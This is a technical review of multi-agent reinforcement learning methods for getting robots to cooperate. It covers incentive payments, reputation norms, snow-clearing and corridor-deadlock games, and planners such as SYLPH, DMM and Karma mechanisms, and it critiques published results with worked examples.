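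A third party can also pay if it benefits from the cooperation. Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville (2024), in *Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives*, simulated three factories that could buy parts from a cheap supplier with little capacity or an expensive one with more. Each factory preferred the cheap supplier, but when they all used it, deliveries were late for everyone. A manager agent learned to pay the factories for their orders, aiming to maximise their combined reward minus its payments. Over 10 runs, the factories' average reward before payments rose by 22.2%, from 0.505 to 0.617, and the payments added only 0.008. Akatsuka and colleagues caution that real companies, unlike the simulated factories, might try to exploit the manager.

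A promise of payment is sometimes enough to get robots to cooperate. *K-Implementation* (2011) studies an outside party that can't change the rules of a game but can make credible promises to pay for certain outcomes. In a Stag Hunt, it could promise to compensate any robot that cooperates alone. This removes the risk of cooperating, and if every robot then cooperates, the outside party pays nothing. The same promise would not be enough in the aisle, because a robot would still gain by leaving the boxes for the other to clear. Robots that learn only by trial and error would also need to receive the compensation a few times before it could change their behavior.

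Owners may not want to reveal their robots' rewards either, although both LIO and DRIVE use that information. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), agents see what others do and use their own rewards to estimate how well the others are doing. These estimates could replace the real rewards only in some cases. They seem most likely to fail when owners value the same result differently, for example when a delay costs one company much more than another.

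*History Matters* (2026) separates money from reward. Each agent has a balance that can't fall below zero, and it chooses both a physical action and how much to pay each of the others. Receiving money doesn't add to an agent's reward, so money is useful only for buying help later. This is closer to how companies use money, but it makes learning harder, because a robot paid to hold a lever may not benefit until much later, when it pays another robot to hold one for it.

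## Snow-clearing robots: reward that depends on reputation

A robot that helps another can be paid for the favour directly, or it can earn a reputation that leads robots it has never met to help it later. Biologists call the second arrangement indirect reciprocity, in which individuals help those who are known to have helped others. Direct reciprocity, in which two partners who keep meeting return each other's favours, is of little use to a delivery robot that rarely sees the same partner twice.

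A designer can make a robot's reward depend on its own reputation or its neighbours' reputations. Alternatively, the designer can leave the reward unchanged and let robots see each other's reputations.

### Clearing snow for everyone

Yuxin Geng and Xingru Chen (2025) wrote reputation into the reward. Their simulated robots move around a grid with piles of snow on it. Clearing a pile costs the robot that does it c and gives every robot b:

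own reward = b × (piles cleared by the group) − c × (piles cleared by this robot)

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* used an earlier version of the game, with six piles, b = 6 and c = 4. A robot gains 2 by clearing a pile that nobody else would have cleared, so the work is worth doing even alone. But it gains 6 if it waits and another robot clears the pile. That makes it a game of Chicken, also known as the snowdrift game.

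In Geng and Chen's version, a robot that clears enough piles earns a good reputation, and each robot learns from a rescaled reward:

rescaled reward = w × own reward + (1 − w) × (sum of the others' rewards)

The weight w depends on the other robots' reputations and on a selfishness parameter. With four robots in good standing and the parameter set to 1, w is 1/4, so a robot gives a weight of 3/4 to the sum of the other three robots' rewards.

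Suppose a robot clears a pile that another robot was about to clear. Its own reward falls by c and the other robot avoids the same loss, so the first robot's rescaled reward changes by −c/4 + 3c/4 = +c/2. A selfish robot would lose c. The table uses the earlier game's numbers and adds reward exchange for comparison, with each robot also keeping a quarter of its own reward.

| What the robot does | Selfish reward | Geng and Chen's formula | Reward exchange | Group total |
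|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears a pile nobody else would | +2 | +14 | +5 | +20 |
| Takes over another robot's pile | −4 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

The formula removes the incentive to wait, but it goes too far, because it also gives the robot 2 points for taking over a pile, which does nothing for the group. Geng and Chen present their rule as a generalisation of reward exchange, but Willis and colleagues divide the shared part equally among the other robots, and Geng and Chen's printed formula does not. Each of the other robots therefore counts three times as much as the robot itself, which corresponds to an SVO of about 72°.

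This may do no harm on a grid, but with real machines it could waste energy, since a robot would gain by taking over a pile even if it used almost three times as much energy as the other robot would have. Dividing the shared part by three would fix this, because the robot would then take over a pile only when it could clear it with less energy than the other robot.

Geng and Chen tested their reward with four robots and five piles of snow, and repeated the training five times. Cooperation collapsed early in training and then recovered. This is a preliminary result from one small simulated game. The researchers also set the threshold for good conduct by hand, and a high threshold can limit how many robots are able to meet it. For example, if a robot had to clear two of the five piles in a round to count as good, at most two of the four robots could do so, even if all four were willing.

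### When a good name pays for itself

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied learners that keep their selfish rewards, without rescaling. When two agents meet, each can give the other a benefit b at a loss of c to itself. (In the aisle with the fallen boxes, c is one minute and b is two.) Each agent is labelled good or bad, and its partner sees the label with probability q. An agent whose label is hidden counts as good.

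Under the simplest rule, called image scoring, helping makes an agent good and refusing makes it bad. The researchers fixed one half of the behaviour, so that agents always refused bad partners, and let them learn what to do with good ones. Helping good partners is stable when

γq > c/b

An agent that refuses saves c now. Its next partner sees the bad label with probability q and then withholds b, a later loss that the agent discounts by γ. Refusing leaves the agent worse off if γqb > c. In the aisle with γ = 0.99, this happens once partners see reputations just over half the time.

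The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with γq in place of relatedness. Patience favours cooperation here because the delayed consequence of defecting is a penalty, unlike in Gathering, where more patient agents defected more.

Under image scoring, an agent that refuses to help a defector gets a bad label, which is a well-known flaw. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) compared several rules, or social norms, in a population of 500 learners that met at random. A central program assigned the labels. The middle columns give the label an agent earns for each act.

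| Norm | Helps a good partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Refuses a bad partner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good | Cooperation |
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad | Defection |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | Defection |

Under both norms that worked, an agent can refuse a defector and keep its good reputation. Image scoring failed here but worked for Geng and colleagues, probably because their agents were designed to refuse bad partners. Chiva Gil's agents had to learn to refuse them, and image scoring penalized them when they did.

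Under the two successful norms, agents that discriminated by reputation competed with plain defectors for a while. Once enough agents discriminated, the population moved quickly to cooperation. Stern Judging needed fewer discriminators to reach this tipping point.

This second approach is attractive when robots have different owners, because Geng and Chen's rescaling works only if somebody can edit every robot's reward. A published reputation is just information, and as Chiva Gil points out, agents can use it if it gives them an advantage.

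### Reputations without a central judge

Somebody still has to decide who is good. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had the agents learn to rate each other. Their method is called Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2). Each agent has one network that chooses whether to cooperate and another that rates its neighbours between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation is a running average of the ratings it receives, and it scales part of the agent's reward:

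reward = β × game reward + (1 − β) × reputation × game reward

Like the incentive function in LIO, the rating network learns from how neighbours behave after responding to its ratings. It adjusts each neighbour's rating according to how well the agent then does with that neighbour. A penalty with weight μ discourages ratings that differ from those other agents gave the same neighbour.

Ren and colleagues placed 400 agents on a square lattice, each playing against its four neighbours, and trained them for 10,000 episodes of 20 steps. They compared LR2 with agents that saw only their neighbours' past actions, and with agents that saw learned reputations but kept their ordinary reward. The table shows the share of cooperative choices after training. In every game, mutual cooperation gives a reward of 1 and mutual defection gives 0.

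| Game | Temptation, sucker payoff | Past actions only | Reputations visible | LR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, mild | 1.1, −0.1 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, harder | 1.3, −0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Snowdrift | 1.3, 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.7, −0.3 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Only the harder prisoner's dilemma needed the change to the reward. In the snowdrift game, which is closest to Geng and Chen's task, visible reputations were nearly sufficient on their own. Geng and Chen's robots might therefore have managed without rescaling the reward, though learning is harder on a grid where robots must find and reach piles of snow than on a lattice where agents choose between two actions.

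LR2 agents went through an early slump too. The agents had not yet learned to rate each other sensibly, so defectors kept their reputations and spread. Cooperators survived in clusters, which grew once the ratings improved. By the end of training, defectors had reputations below 0.1. Cooperators averaged only about 0.75 in the hardest of these runs, so the agents marked down defectors more readily than they gave cooperators high ratings.

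A little pressure to agree increased cooperation, which was highest when μ was 0.2. When temptation was strongest, cooperation was lowest when agreement had as much weight as reward.

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in the reward formula. Reputation multiplies losses as well as gains, so when a partner defects, a cooperator with a good reputation loses more than one with a bad reputation. In the aisle, no payoff is above zero, so a bad reputation becomes an advantage. With β at 0.5, a reputation of 0 halves every delay counted in the robot's reward. A designer would first have to shift the payoffs upwards, and a lone cooperator's payoff could still be below zero.

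Song and colleagues' own method, COOPER, does not change the game's reward. Each agent combines its neighbours' opinions (gossip) with its own last two encounters with a partner, and learns from the game alone how to form and use reputations. In groups of ten, cooperation fell noticeably when the researchers removed the gossip. It never emerged when they removed the agents' own experience, because the agents then had no first-hand information to pass on.

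These agents developed their norms on their own, and some are strange. On a fully connected network, agents tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had defected against. An operator who took a high score to mean "reliable" could badly misread such a system. COOPER also increased cooperation only moderately in a gridworld coin game.

Learning is hard in all these systems because the reward for a good deed arrives indirectly. Somebody sees the deed, rates it and passes the rating on, and a third party then acts on it. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Reciprocity Gradient* that ordinary trial and error tends to miss the link between deed and reward, so agents fall back on always helping or never helping. In their method, an agent builds models of how the others judge and respond, then uses them to calculate how a change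 in its own behaviour would affect its reward. A single such agent, placed in an established population, reached 99% of the return from full cooperation. LR2 collapsed to constant behaviour in the same tests, though it was designed for populations in which everyone learns together, and the population in these tests was fixed.

### One witness per game

In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues examined how much agents need to see of each other's dealings. Thirty learners played a prisoner's dilemma, each choosing a partner in every round. Each agent remembered only the last action it knew of by each other agent, and there were no ratings or norms.

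When that memory held only an agent's own encounters, mutual cooperation stayed below 20%. It rose above 40% when both partners learned from the choice, not just the one that chose. It passed 90% when the researchers then added to each game one randomly picked observer that remembered what both players did.

With observers, agents chose about four different partners per episode instead of one or two. Most learned tit-for-tat, which here means copying the partner's last known action, even if that action was toward another agent. Defectors then found few agents to exploit. In a population of 50, cooperation fell to about 85%, and adding a second observer raised it back above 90%.

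This is encouraging for robots, because a passing robot can often see whether another stopped to help. However, the agents in this study could always identify each other and never misread an action. They could also choose their partners, whereas a robot in a corridor has to deal with whichever robot is coming the other way.

Two robots that meet repeatedly don't need witnesses to sustain cooperation. Morri and colleagues added direct reciprocity to their method, in which an agent adds an estimate of its partner's return to its own. Without reciprocity, this cooperative agent is easy to exploit. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, it received 0.7 per round against PPO, a standard learning algorithm, which received 3.7.

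So the agent also learns a hostile policy by subtracting the estimate instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how much worse off its partner's actions leave it than a cooperative partner's would have. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and goes back to cooperating.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Combined reward per round |
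|---|---|
| Two PPO agents | 2.00 |
| PPO with a switching agent | 5.99 |
| Best possible | 6.00 |

The PPO agent kept its own selfish reward throughout. It cooperated because its partner made defection unprofitable.

Retaliation was less useful in a small version of Cleanup. The switching agent tried to zap its partner about 60,000 times during training, compared with 31,000 for the purely cooperative agent, and the pair's total reward averaged 16 instead of 18. The runs varied enough that this difference may be chance. Still, a partner can't clean while it is out of action, and a robot that blocks another in retaliation may also obstruct the corridor.

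### Eight-year-olds and a robot with a record

All of the work above was done in simulation. In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025) tested whether people judge a physical robot by how it treated somebody else. They recruited 131 children aged 8 to 10 at one school.

The game was a Stag Hunt with LEGO bricks. A child and a small wheeled robot called Dash each started with three bricks and chose whether to play them. If both played, each ended up with five. A player who held back kept three, and one who played alone lost all three. Before taking a turn, each child watched the robot either play its bricks or keep them in a game with another child, whom the researchers had asked to cooperate. The researchers excluded 15 children from the analysis because the child in the demonstration kept the bricks instead of playing them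 as asked.

Of the 58 children who had seen the robot cooperate, 81% played their bricks, compared with 36% of the 58 who had seen it refuse. This large effect comes from a single observation.

A researcher outside the room operated the robot, so it learned nothing. Neto and colleagues put the two percentages into a simulation in which a learning algorithm played 2,000 rounds. In each round, the algorithm met a player who had watched the previous round and who cooperated at the children's rates.

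The sums show why this is harder than it looks:

- Holding back always earns 3 bricks.
- Playing earns 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 on average if the robot also played last time.
- Playing earns only 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 if it held back last time.

A robot that habitually holds back will usually get a lower reward if it cooperates only once. It has to cooperate twice in a row to learn that cooperation increases its reward.

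The simplest algorithm cooperated about 95% of the time. It usually took the action with the best average reward so far and picked at random once in 128 rounds. An algorithm that added a bonus for less-tried actions cooperated 93% of the time. Thompson sampling, which chooses each action according to how likely it seems to be the best, cooperated 60% of the time. The researchers had tuned the first two algorithms for this game, so the ranking may not carry over to others. The simplest algorithm's cooperation depended on at least 60% of players cooperating after seeing the robot cooperate.

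The children's behaviour did carry enough information for a machine to learn from, but the game was an easy case. In a Stag Hunt, the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will, so no child could gain by cheating a cooperative robot. In the aisle or the snow game, people can gain by exploiting a robot they know to be helpful. The simulation also assumed that players would keep responding as the children had after one viewing, but children who met the robot every day might not.

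### Who keeps the record, and what if it is wrong

Within one company's fleet, the operator's software can log which robot cleared what, but the operator still has to choose what to count. A rule that counts piles gives the same credit for a dusting of snow as for a frozen bank, and robots that learn from it will look for the dustings. A robot with a worn battery may also get a poor reputation for a fault it can't control.

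Missing observations weaken the incentive in proportion, as the condition γq > c/b shows. False ones are worse. Suppose a fraction e of the labels that robots see are wrong, in both directions. Helping then raises the chance of being helped next time by q(1 − 2e) instead of q, and the condition becomes

γq(1 − 2e) > c/b

In the aisle, with γ = 0.99 and labels visible 80% of the time, the left side is 0.63 when one label in ten is wrong, which is above the required 0.5. It falls to 0.48 if one in five is wrong, so a selfish learner will leave the boxes where they are.

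Labelling errors can also spread. Under image scoring, a robot that refuses a partner wrongly labelled bad is then labelled bad itself, and so is the next robot that refuses it. Stern Judging protects the first robot only if its judge sees the same wrong label. Private opinions are therefore riskier than a shared record, which is probably why some pressure to agree helped the LR2 agents.

Agreement is a poor measure of accuracy, though. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) describes a robot swarm that votes on what its members have observed. Robots that voted with the outcome receive reputation tokens, and those that voted against it lose them. This gradually reduces the influence of faulty robots, provided most of the swarm is right. If fog blinds most of the cameras, the few robots that can still see will lose tokens for voting correctly.

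In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), robots could vote to expel suspected saboteurs. A rule designed to catch collusion flagged robots whose estimates lay close to the swarm's average. As honest robots converged on the right answer, their estimates moved close to the average, and the swarm expelled many of them. The swarm shrank in much the same way in demonstrations with physical robots as in the matching simulations.

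Repeated checks can make exclusion more reliable. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) measured trust values on the links between real robots and used them to simulate swarms of up to 500. The time the swarm took to classify every link correctly barely changed with the number of malicious robots and rose only slightly as honest robots were added. Telling a lazy snow-clearing robot from an unlucky one takes finer judgement than spotting robots that don't belong, which was the task in that study. The evidence needed to tell them apart is also often lost once the snow is gone.

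## Robots in narrow corridors: learning when to give way

Two robots that meet head-on in a corridor only wide enough for one have to decide immediately which one backs up, but a reputation takes many encounters to build.

Researchers study how robots give way in narrow corridors as part of multi-agent pathfinding. In the standard version, the map is a grid, and each robot has a start cell and a goal cell. At every time step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Two robots can't occupy the same cell, and robots in neighbouring cells can't swap places in a single step. The task is to get every robot to its goal in as few steps as possible.

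A central planner can compute all the paths together, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of robots. If each robot can move in four directions or wait, ten robots have almost ten million joint moves at every step. Learned planners avoid this by having each robot choose its own move from what it observes, usually with a copy of one shared network.

The shared network causes problems in a corridor because two robots facing each other see mirror images of the same scene and make the same choice. If both push forward, they deadlock and neither can move. If both back off and then return, they are in a livelock, where they keep moving but make no progress.

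### A coordination problem with some greed

Suppose two robots meet in a corridor with a recess beside it. Each is ten steps from its goal and loses 0.3 points for every step it spends away from it. Giving way takes four extra steps. If neither gives way, they stay stuck for the remaining 200 steps. If both give way, they each lose four steps and meet again, and then one of them gives way. In each pair of totals, robot A's comes first.

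| | B gives way | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | −4.8, −4.8 (on average) | −4.2, −3 |
| **A insists** | −3, −4.2 | −60, −60 |

There is some greed, because a robot does better by insisting when the other gives way. There is no fear, because a robot that gives way to a stubborn one scores 1.2 points below a clear run, while one that insists scores 57 below. The table also fails two of the conditions that Leibo and colleagues set for a social dilemma, because giving way together is worse than giving way alone and worse than taking turns.

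The corridor is mainly a coordination problem, and concern for others doesn't solve it. Under a team reward, the two good outcomes both total −7.2, so neither robot has a reason to prefer one. Two considerate robots might both step aside. In *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025) note that robots at a doorway with identical incentives and information likewise have several equally good solutions, and that they can deadlock or swing back and forth unless something breaks the symmetry.

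Random choices help only partly. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) trained four planners on a corridor with one side cell. The planners imitated two demonstrations, with a different robot stepping aside in each. When either robot could still give way, three of the planners produced a workable pair of moves only about half the time. Each robot had correctly learned to go half the time and wait half the time, but the robots chose independently, so both went in about a quarter of cases and both waited in about another quarter.

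In the fourth planner, DMM, robots exchange tentative choices before they move. Each starts with a random preference, sends it to its neighbours and revises it over several rounds. The moves were compatible 94.8% of the time with four rounds and 99.9% with twelve. To help the robots learn this, Vyaltsev and colleagues mixed correct moves into the exchanged choices during training. When they phased out this help, DMM did no better than the other planners.

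### Choosing a partner

*Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas* (He, Duhan and colleagues, 2024) presents SYLPH, a planner that breaks the symmetry between robots by giving them different social value orientations (SVOs). An SVO is an angle that sets how much a robot weighs another's reward against its own. Designers usually fix each agent's SVO in advance, but SYLPH robots choose and update their own, because a robot that should yield at one doorway may need to go first at the next.

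Each robot applies its SVO to a single partner. He and colleagues argue that an average over all nearby robots would mix in many that have nothing to do with the conflict. The program finds partners as follows:

1. It computes each robot's shortest path to its goal, ignoring the other robots.
2. It looks for cells that two paths share and that the robots would leave in different directions. Cells where both travel the same way don't count.
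3. For each such cell, it adds 0.95 to the power of the number of steps that each robot needs to get there, so nearby conflicts count for more.
4. Each robot's partner is the one with the largest total. A robot with no conflicts is its own partner.

Suppose two robots face each other with three empty cells between them, and each has to pass through the other's cell. Their paths share five cells, which each robot reaches after 0 to 4 steps, so their overlap is 2 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴) = 9.05. If a third robot's path crosses the first robot's at a single cell, ten steps away for both, the overlap between those two is 2 × 0.95¹⁰ = 1.20. The first robot therefore chooses the robot in front of it as its partner. It keeps this partner until their paths no longer conflict, even if a larger conflict appears elsewhere.

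A robot's partner may have chosen a third robot instead, which can easily happen when several robots queue at one door.

### Two rewards, crossed in training

In the underlying reward, a robot loses 0.3 for each step away from its goal, 2 for a collision, and 1 for each robot that it keeps from its goal or forces into a much longer route. It loses nothing while waiting at its goal. Even a completely selfish robot therefore has some reason to keep out of the way.

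SYLPH makes two decisions at each step, a move and an SVO, and each has its own reward:

reward for the move = cos Z × own reward + sin Z × partner's reward

reward for the SVO = (own reward + partner's reward) / ρ

Z is the robot's SVO, which takes one of five settings between 0° and 45°, and ρ is a constant that scales the reward. He and colleagues stop at 45° because each robot still has to reach its own goal.

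Many learning algorithms use an advantage, an estimate of how much better a choice turned out than the average choice in the same situation. SYLPH has one advantage for the move, based on the move reward, and another for the SVO. During training, it updates the moves with the SVO advantage and the SVO with the move advantage, rather than updating each with its own. This is meant to teach a robot moves that help the pair, even if the robot itself does worse in the short term, while its choice of SVO gets feedback from how well the moves worked.

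Because the pair's reward doesn't contain Z, the SVO angle has little direct influence on which moves the training reinforces. The network takes as input the robot's own SVO and the SVOs of robots linked to it through partnerships. An SVO in SYLPH therefore seems to work largely as a signal of who will give way, which is useful in a coordination problem.

An announcement is useful only if the robot sticks to it. If two robots both switched from selfish to considerate at once, their conflict would remain unresolved. He and colleagues therefore add a training term that keeps a robot's SVO close to its previous value while its path overlaps heavily with its partner's, and lets the SVO change more freely as the conflict clears.

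### A mistake in the argument for selfish defaults

He et al. claim that between 0° and 45° a robot's move reward never rises as its SVO increases. From this they conclude that a robot with no conflict will tend to be selfish. The table tests the claim on four combinations of rewards.

| Own reward | Partner's reward | Move reward at 0° | Move reward at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.30 | −0.42 |
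| −0.3 | −2 | −0.30 | −1.63 |
| −2 | −0.3 | −2.00 | −1.63 |
| −2 | 0 | −2.00 | −1.41 |

The claim fails in the last two rows. A robot that collides while its partner sits safely at its goal gets −2 if selfish and about −1.41 if as considerate as SYLPH allows. The published proof omits a minus sign when rearranging an inequality. The reward falls over the whole range from selfish to most considerate only if the partner loses at least as much as the robot.

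The conclusion still holds in open space, where both robots lose 0.3 per step and selfishness scores better. But in a conflict, a robot that has just taken a penalty can improve its score by raising its social value orientation (SVO), even if this helps no one. The crossed training matters here because the choice of SVO is trained on the move reward.

The error may do little harm, since it pushes the penalised robot towards giving way, which is what the designers wanted. It would matter more if someone reused the formula with positive rewards, or read a robot's SVO as a measure of how much it was helping. Training the SVO on the pair's reward alone would fix the error, because changing the angle doesn't change that reward.

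### The more considerate robot pays

SYLPH also checks the robots' moves for collisions in order of SVO, starting with the most considerate robot. If a robot tries to drive into a wall, the program makes it wait and gives it the collision penalty of −2. If two robots would hit each other, the program makes a robot wait, and only the one with the higher SVO gets the penalty. Making one robot wait can put it in the way of another, so the program rechecks the affected robots until no collisions remain.

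Penalising the considerate robot turns the SVO into a right of way, although the rule looks perverse. A robot with a high SVO learns to plan around its neighbours, and one with a low SVO can usually keep going. The pair's total reward is the same whichever robot takes the penalty, so the rule doesn't make consideration worse for the pair. As published, the rule penalises neither robot when their SVOs are equal, which must happen fairly often with only five settings.

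### What produced the improvement

He and colleagues began with two robots that had to swap ends of a corridor. In 80% of the training cases, the corridor had two recesses. The rest used an I-shaped map, with room to pass only at the ends. SYLPH got both robots to their goals. A modified version of PRIMAL, an earlier learned planner with no SVO, averaged about 1.7 goals out of 2. He and colleagues explain this average by saying that PRIMAL reached two goals on every map with recesses and one on every I-shaped map. That would average 1.8, so PRIMAL must have done slightly worse than they suggest.

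They then added SYLPH's parts to PRIMAL one at a time, with eight robots and a limit of 256 steps. They first added a new network component with a memory, then everything related to SVO except the collision rule, and finally the collision rule. The first three columns show how much shorter the episodes became than with PRIMAL.

| Version | Random obstacles | Rooms | Mazes | Blocking in mazes | Robots at goal in mazes |
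|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMAL | – | – | – | 27.2 | 7.38 |
| + new network | 13.9% | 4.7% | 16.4% | 14.5 | 7.56 |
| + SVO | 29.7% | 15.9% | 43.1% | 1.7 | 7.84 |
| + collision rule | 38.9% | 33.0% | 58.9% | 0.5 | 7.98 |

In mazes, where long corridors and dead ends cause the most conflicts, the full system shortened episodes by 58.9% and almost eliminated blocking. The SVO step accounts for about 27 of those 59 percentage points, and the new network and the collision rule for about 16 each. The network, which does not involve social preferences, removed nearly half of the blocking. In the room maps, the collision rule contributed more than SVO did.

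These shares are rough. The collision rule needs SVOs to work, so some of its benefit is due to them. But the step that added SVOs also added partner selection and communication between robots, either of which might help without any change to the rewards.

Training failed when He and colleagues drew a new random SVO for every robot at every step, but it worked when each robot kept its random SVO for a whole episode or until it changed partners. In training, the robots that kept their random SVOs did only slightly worse on the random and room maps than robots that had learned to choose theirs, but clearly worse in mazes. In later tests on 200 cases per map type, the robots with learned SVOs did significantly better on all three types.

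That fits the view of the corridor as a coordination problem. In easier maps, it seems enough for the robots to stay different from each other for a while. Choosing the right robot to give way matters more in a maze, where one robot may have a recess behind it and the other a long dead end.

### Comparison with other planners

On 32 × 32 maps with up to 300 robots, SYLPH did better than two other learned planners, SCRIMP and DCC. It also beat the central planner EECBS on random and room maps. But LNS2, another central planner, did better than every other planner in the comparison, including SYLPH. LNS2 starts with paths that may collide and repeatedly replans groups of conflicting robots until the collisions are gone. With 200 robots on a random map, LNS2 took an average of 1.6 seconds and SYLPH took 101, partly because LNS2 runs as C++ code, which is faster than SYLPH's Python.

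Learned planners have improved since then. In *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (2025), SCRIMP did significantly worse than newer planners on mazes and random maps, so beating it is no longer strong evidence that a planner is good. Efficiency remained a weak point for a while. A planner in *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) got robots to their goals in mazes, but its path cost was on average 1.4 times that of the central planner LaCAM\*.

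DMM has now outperformed LNS2, solving 1,598 of 1,600 tasks with up to 8,000 robots. LNS2 solved 1,411, with ten minutes per task. DMM doesn't use SVO. It first imitated expert solutions, then trained on a team reward that penalised blocked moves and time away from goals. To reduce the noise in this shared reward, Vyaltsev and colleagues compared 24 runs of the same task and reinforced the choices made in the better ones.

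So robots don't need individual social preferences to get through corridors, provided they can exchange tentative choices and learn from good examples. But DMM isn't fully decentralised, because in these tests a central program checked every joint move and changed any that would have caused a collision.

### Eight robots on real floors

He et al. also ran SYLPH on eight physical robots. They used the network they had trained in the simulator and did not train it further. The robots measured about 23 × 20 cm and drove on a grid of 30 cm cells. Their wheels let them move in all four directions without turning. They reached their goals without collisions on a random map, a room map and a maze.

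The setup avoided most of the difficulties that a building would add. A motion-capture system supplied the accurate robot positions that SYLPH assumes. Real walls would have blocked the cameras' view, so the obstacles existed only in software, and a robot that misjudged a corner would not have hit a physical wall.

Timing was another problem. In the simulator, all robots move at once, so one can enter a cell just as another leaves it. If the robot in front is late, the one behind runs into it. A central computer kept an action dependency graph, a record of which moves had to finish before others could start, and sent each robot its next move only once the cell ahead was clear. This prevented delays from causing collisions, but robots sometimes had to wait.

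The test shows that real robots can carry out SYLPH's plans when something else handles positions and timing. He and colleagues report no comparison with another planner on the same robots, so the test doesn't show how much SVO helped.

### Priority earned by giving way

SYLPH has no record of who gave way last time, so the same robot could keep giving way. *Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding* (Riehl, Schlapbach and colleagues, 2026) uses such a record in place of learned altruism. Each robot has a balance of Karma, a credit that it can't trade. Giving way raises the balance, which makes the robot less likely to have to give way next time.

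Each robot first plans its shortest path. When two paths conflict, both robots work out how many extra steps a detour would take. Riehl and colleagues compared three rules for deciding which one takes it:

- *Egoistic:* the robot that discovers the conflict asks the other to change its path. The other agrees only if this costs it nothing, and otherwise the first robot takes the detour.
- *Altruistic:* the robot with the shorter detour takes it.
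- *Karma:* the robot with the lower value of detour + τ × Karma takes it. It then gains Karma equal to the length of its detour, and the other robot loses the same amount.

The number τ sets how much the past counts. At τ = 0, the Karma rule is the same as the altruistic one. Ties go to a random robot.

Suppose A and B keep meeting at a place where A's detour takes 2 steps and B's takes 3. Under the altruistic rule, A gives way every time. With τ = 0.5, the first three meetings go like this:

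| Meeting | A's value | B's value | Takes the detour | Karma afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 | A | 2, −2 |
| 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 | B | −1, 1 |
| 3 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | A | 1, −1 |

A has now lost four steps and B three. Under the altruistic rule, A would have lost six and B none, so sharing the delay added one step to the total.

Riehl and colleagues tested the rules in simulated warehouses of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 15 × 15 cells, where robots picked up and delivered items for 100 steps. With τ at 0.5, average delivery times were similar to those under the other two rules, but the times varied less between deliveries. Larger values of τ slowed deliveries, because robots with short detours refused them more often. A simpler method, in which robots planned one after another and never revised their paths, completed the fewest deliveries.

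The close averages are unsurprising because every rule requires one particular robot to move, so even egoistic robots don't both refuse to give way. Most of the benefit in a corridor comes from having a rule at all. Karma adds fairness, which would matter to a customer waiting for a delivery or to companies that share a building.

Companies would need to change when a robot's balance resets. In these simulations, it returned to zero each time the robot picked up an item, so giving way on one delivery gave it no credit on the next. The reset evens out delays between deliveries, but a robot could still give way more than its share over a whole day. The rule also depends on robots reporting their detours honestly. A robot that exaggerated its detour would get priority more often, and the amount deducted from its balance would depend on the other robot's detour. None of the simulated robots exaggerated,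 and Riehl and colleagues didn't test the method on hardware.

### When learning helps with deadlocks

If a simple rule can settle who goes first, learning has to offer something more. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, looked for the conditions in which it does. The robots moved on grid maps of warehouses and a production site, and their reward mixed individual and team parts:

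- +0.5 the first time a robot reaches its own goal
- +1 for every robot once they are all at their goals at the same time
- −1 for each collision a robot is involved in

Giving a robot half a point the first time it reaches its goal makes it easier for the robot to give way. A robot parked at its goal in a dead end keeps the half point if it leaves to let another robot out, and the larger reward comes only after both have reached their goals. In SYLPH, by contrast, a robot that leaves its goal loses 0.3 per step until it returns, though it also avoids the penalty for blocking.

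Müller trained four robots with two learning algorithms, PPO and IMPALA. In each case the robots shared one network, and each robot saw only the 5 × 5 cells around it. Müller compared both algorithms with CBS, a central planner that looks for the best set of collision-free paths, and MA-A\*, in which robots search for their own paths and deal with conflicts as they arise. The table shows how many of 100 random tasks each method solved within one minute.

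| Layout | MA-A\* | CBS | IMPALA | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse with open aisles | 100 | 83 | 90 | 96 |
| Warehouse with dead-end aisles | 23 | 33 | 88 | 100 |
| Fishbone warehouse | 44 | 80 | 98 | 94 |
| Production site | 34 | 77 | 93 | 97 |

Learning made the biggest difference in the warehouse with dead ends, where robots often had to back out for each other. Where aisles were open, the simple search solved everything without training. Müller concludes that learning is worthwhile in cramped, busy layouts, but that fixed rules remain competitive where robots have room to avoid each other.

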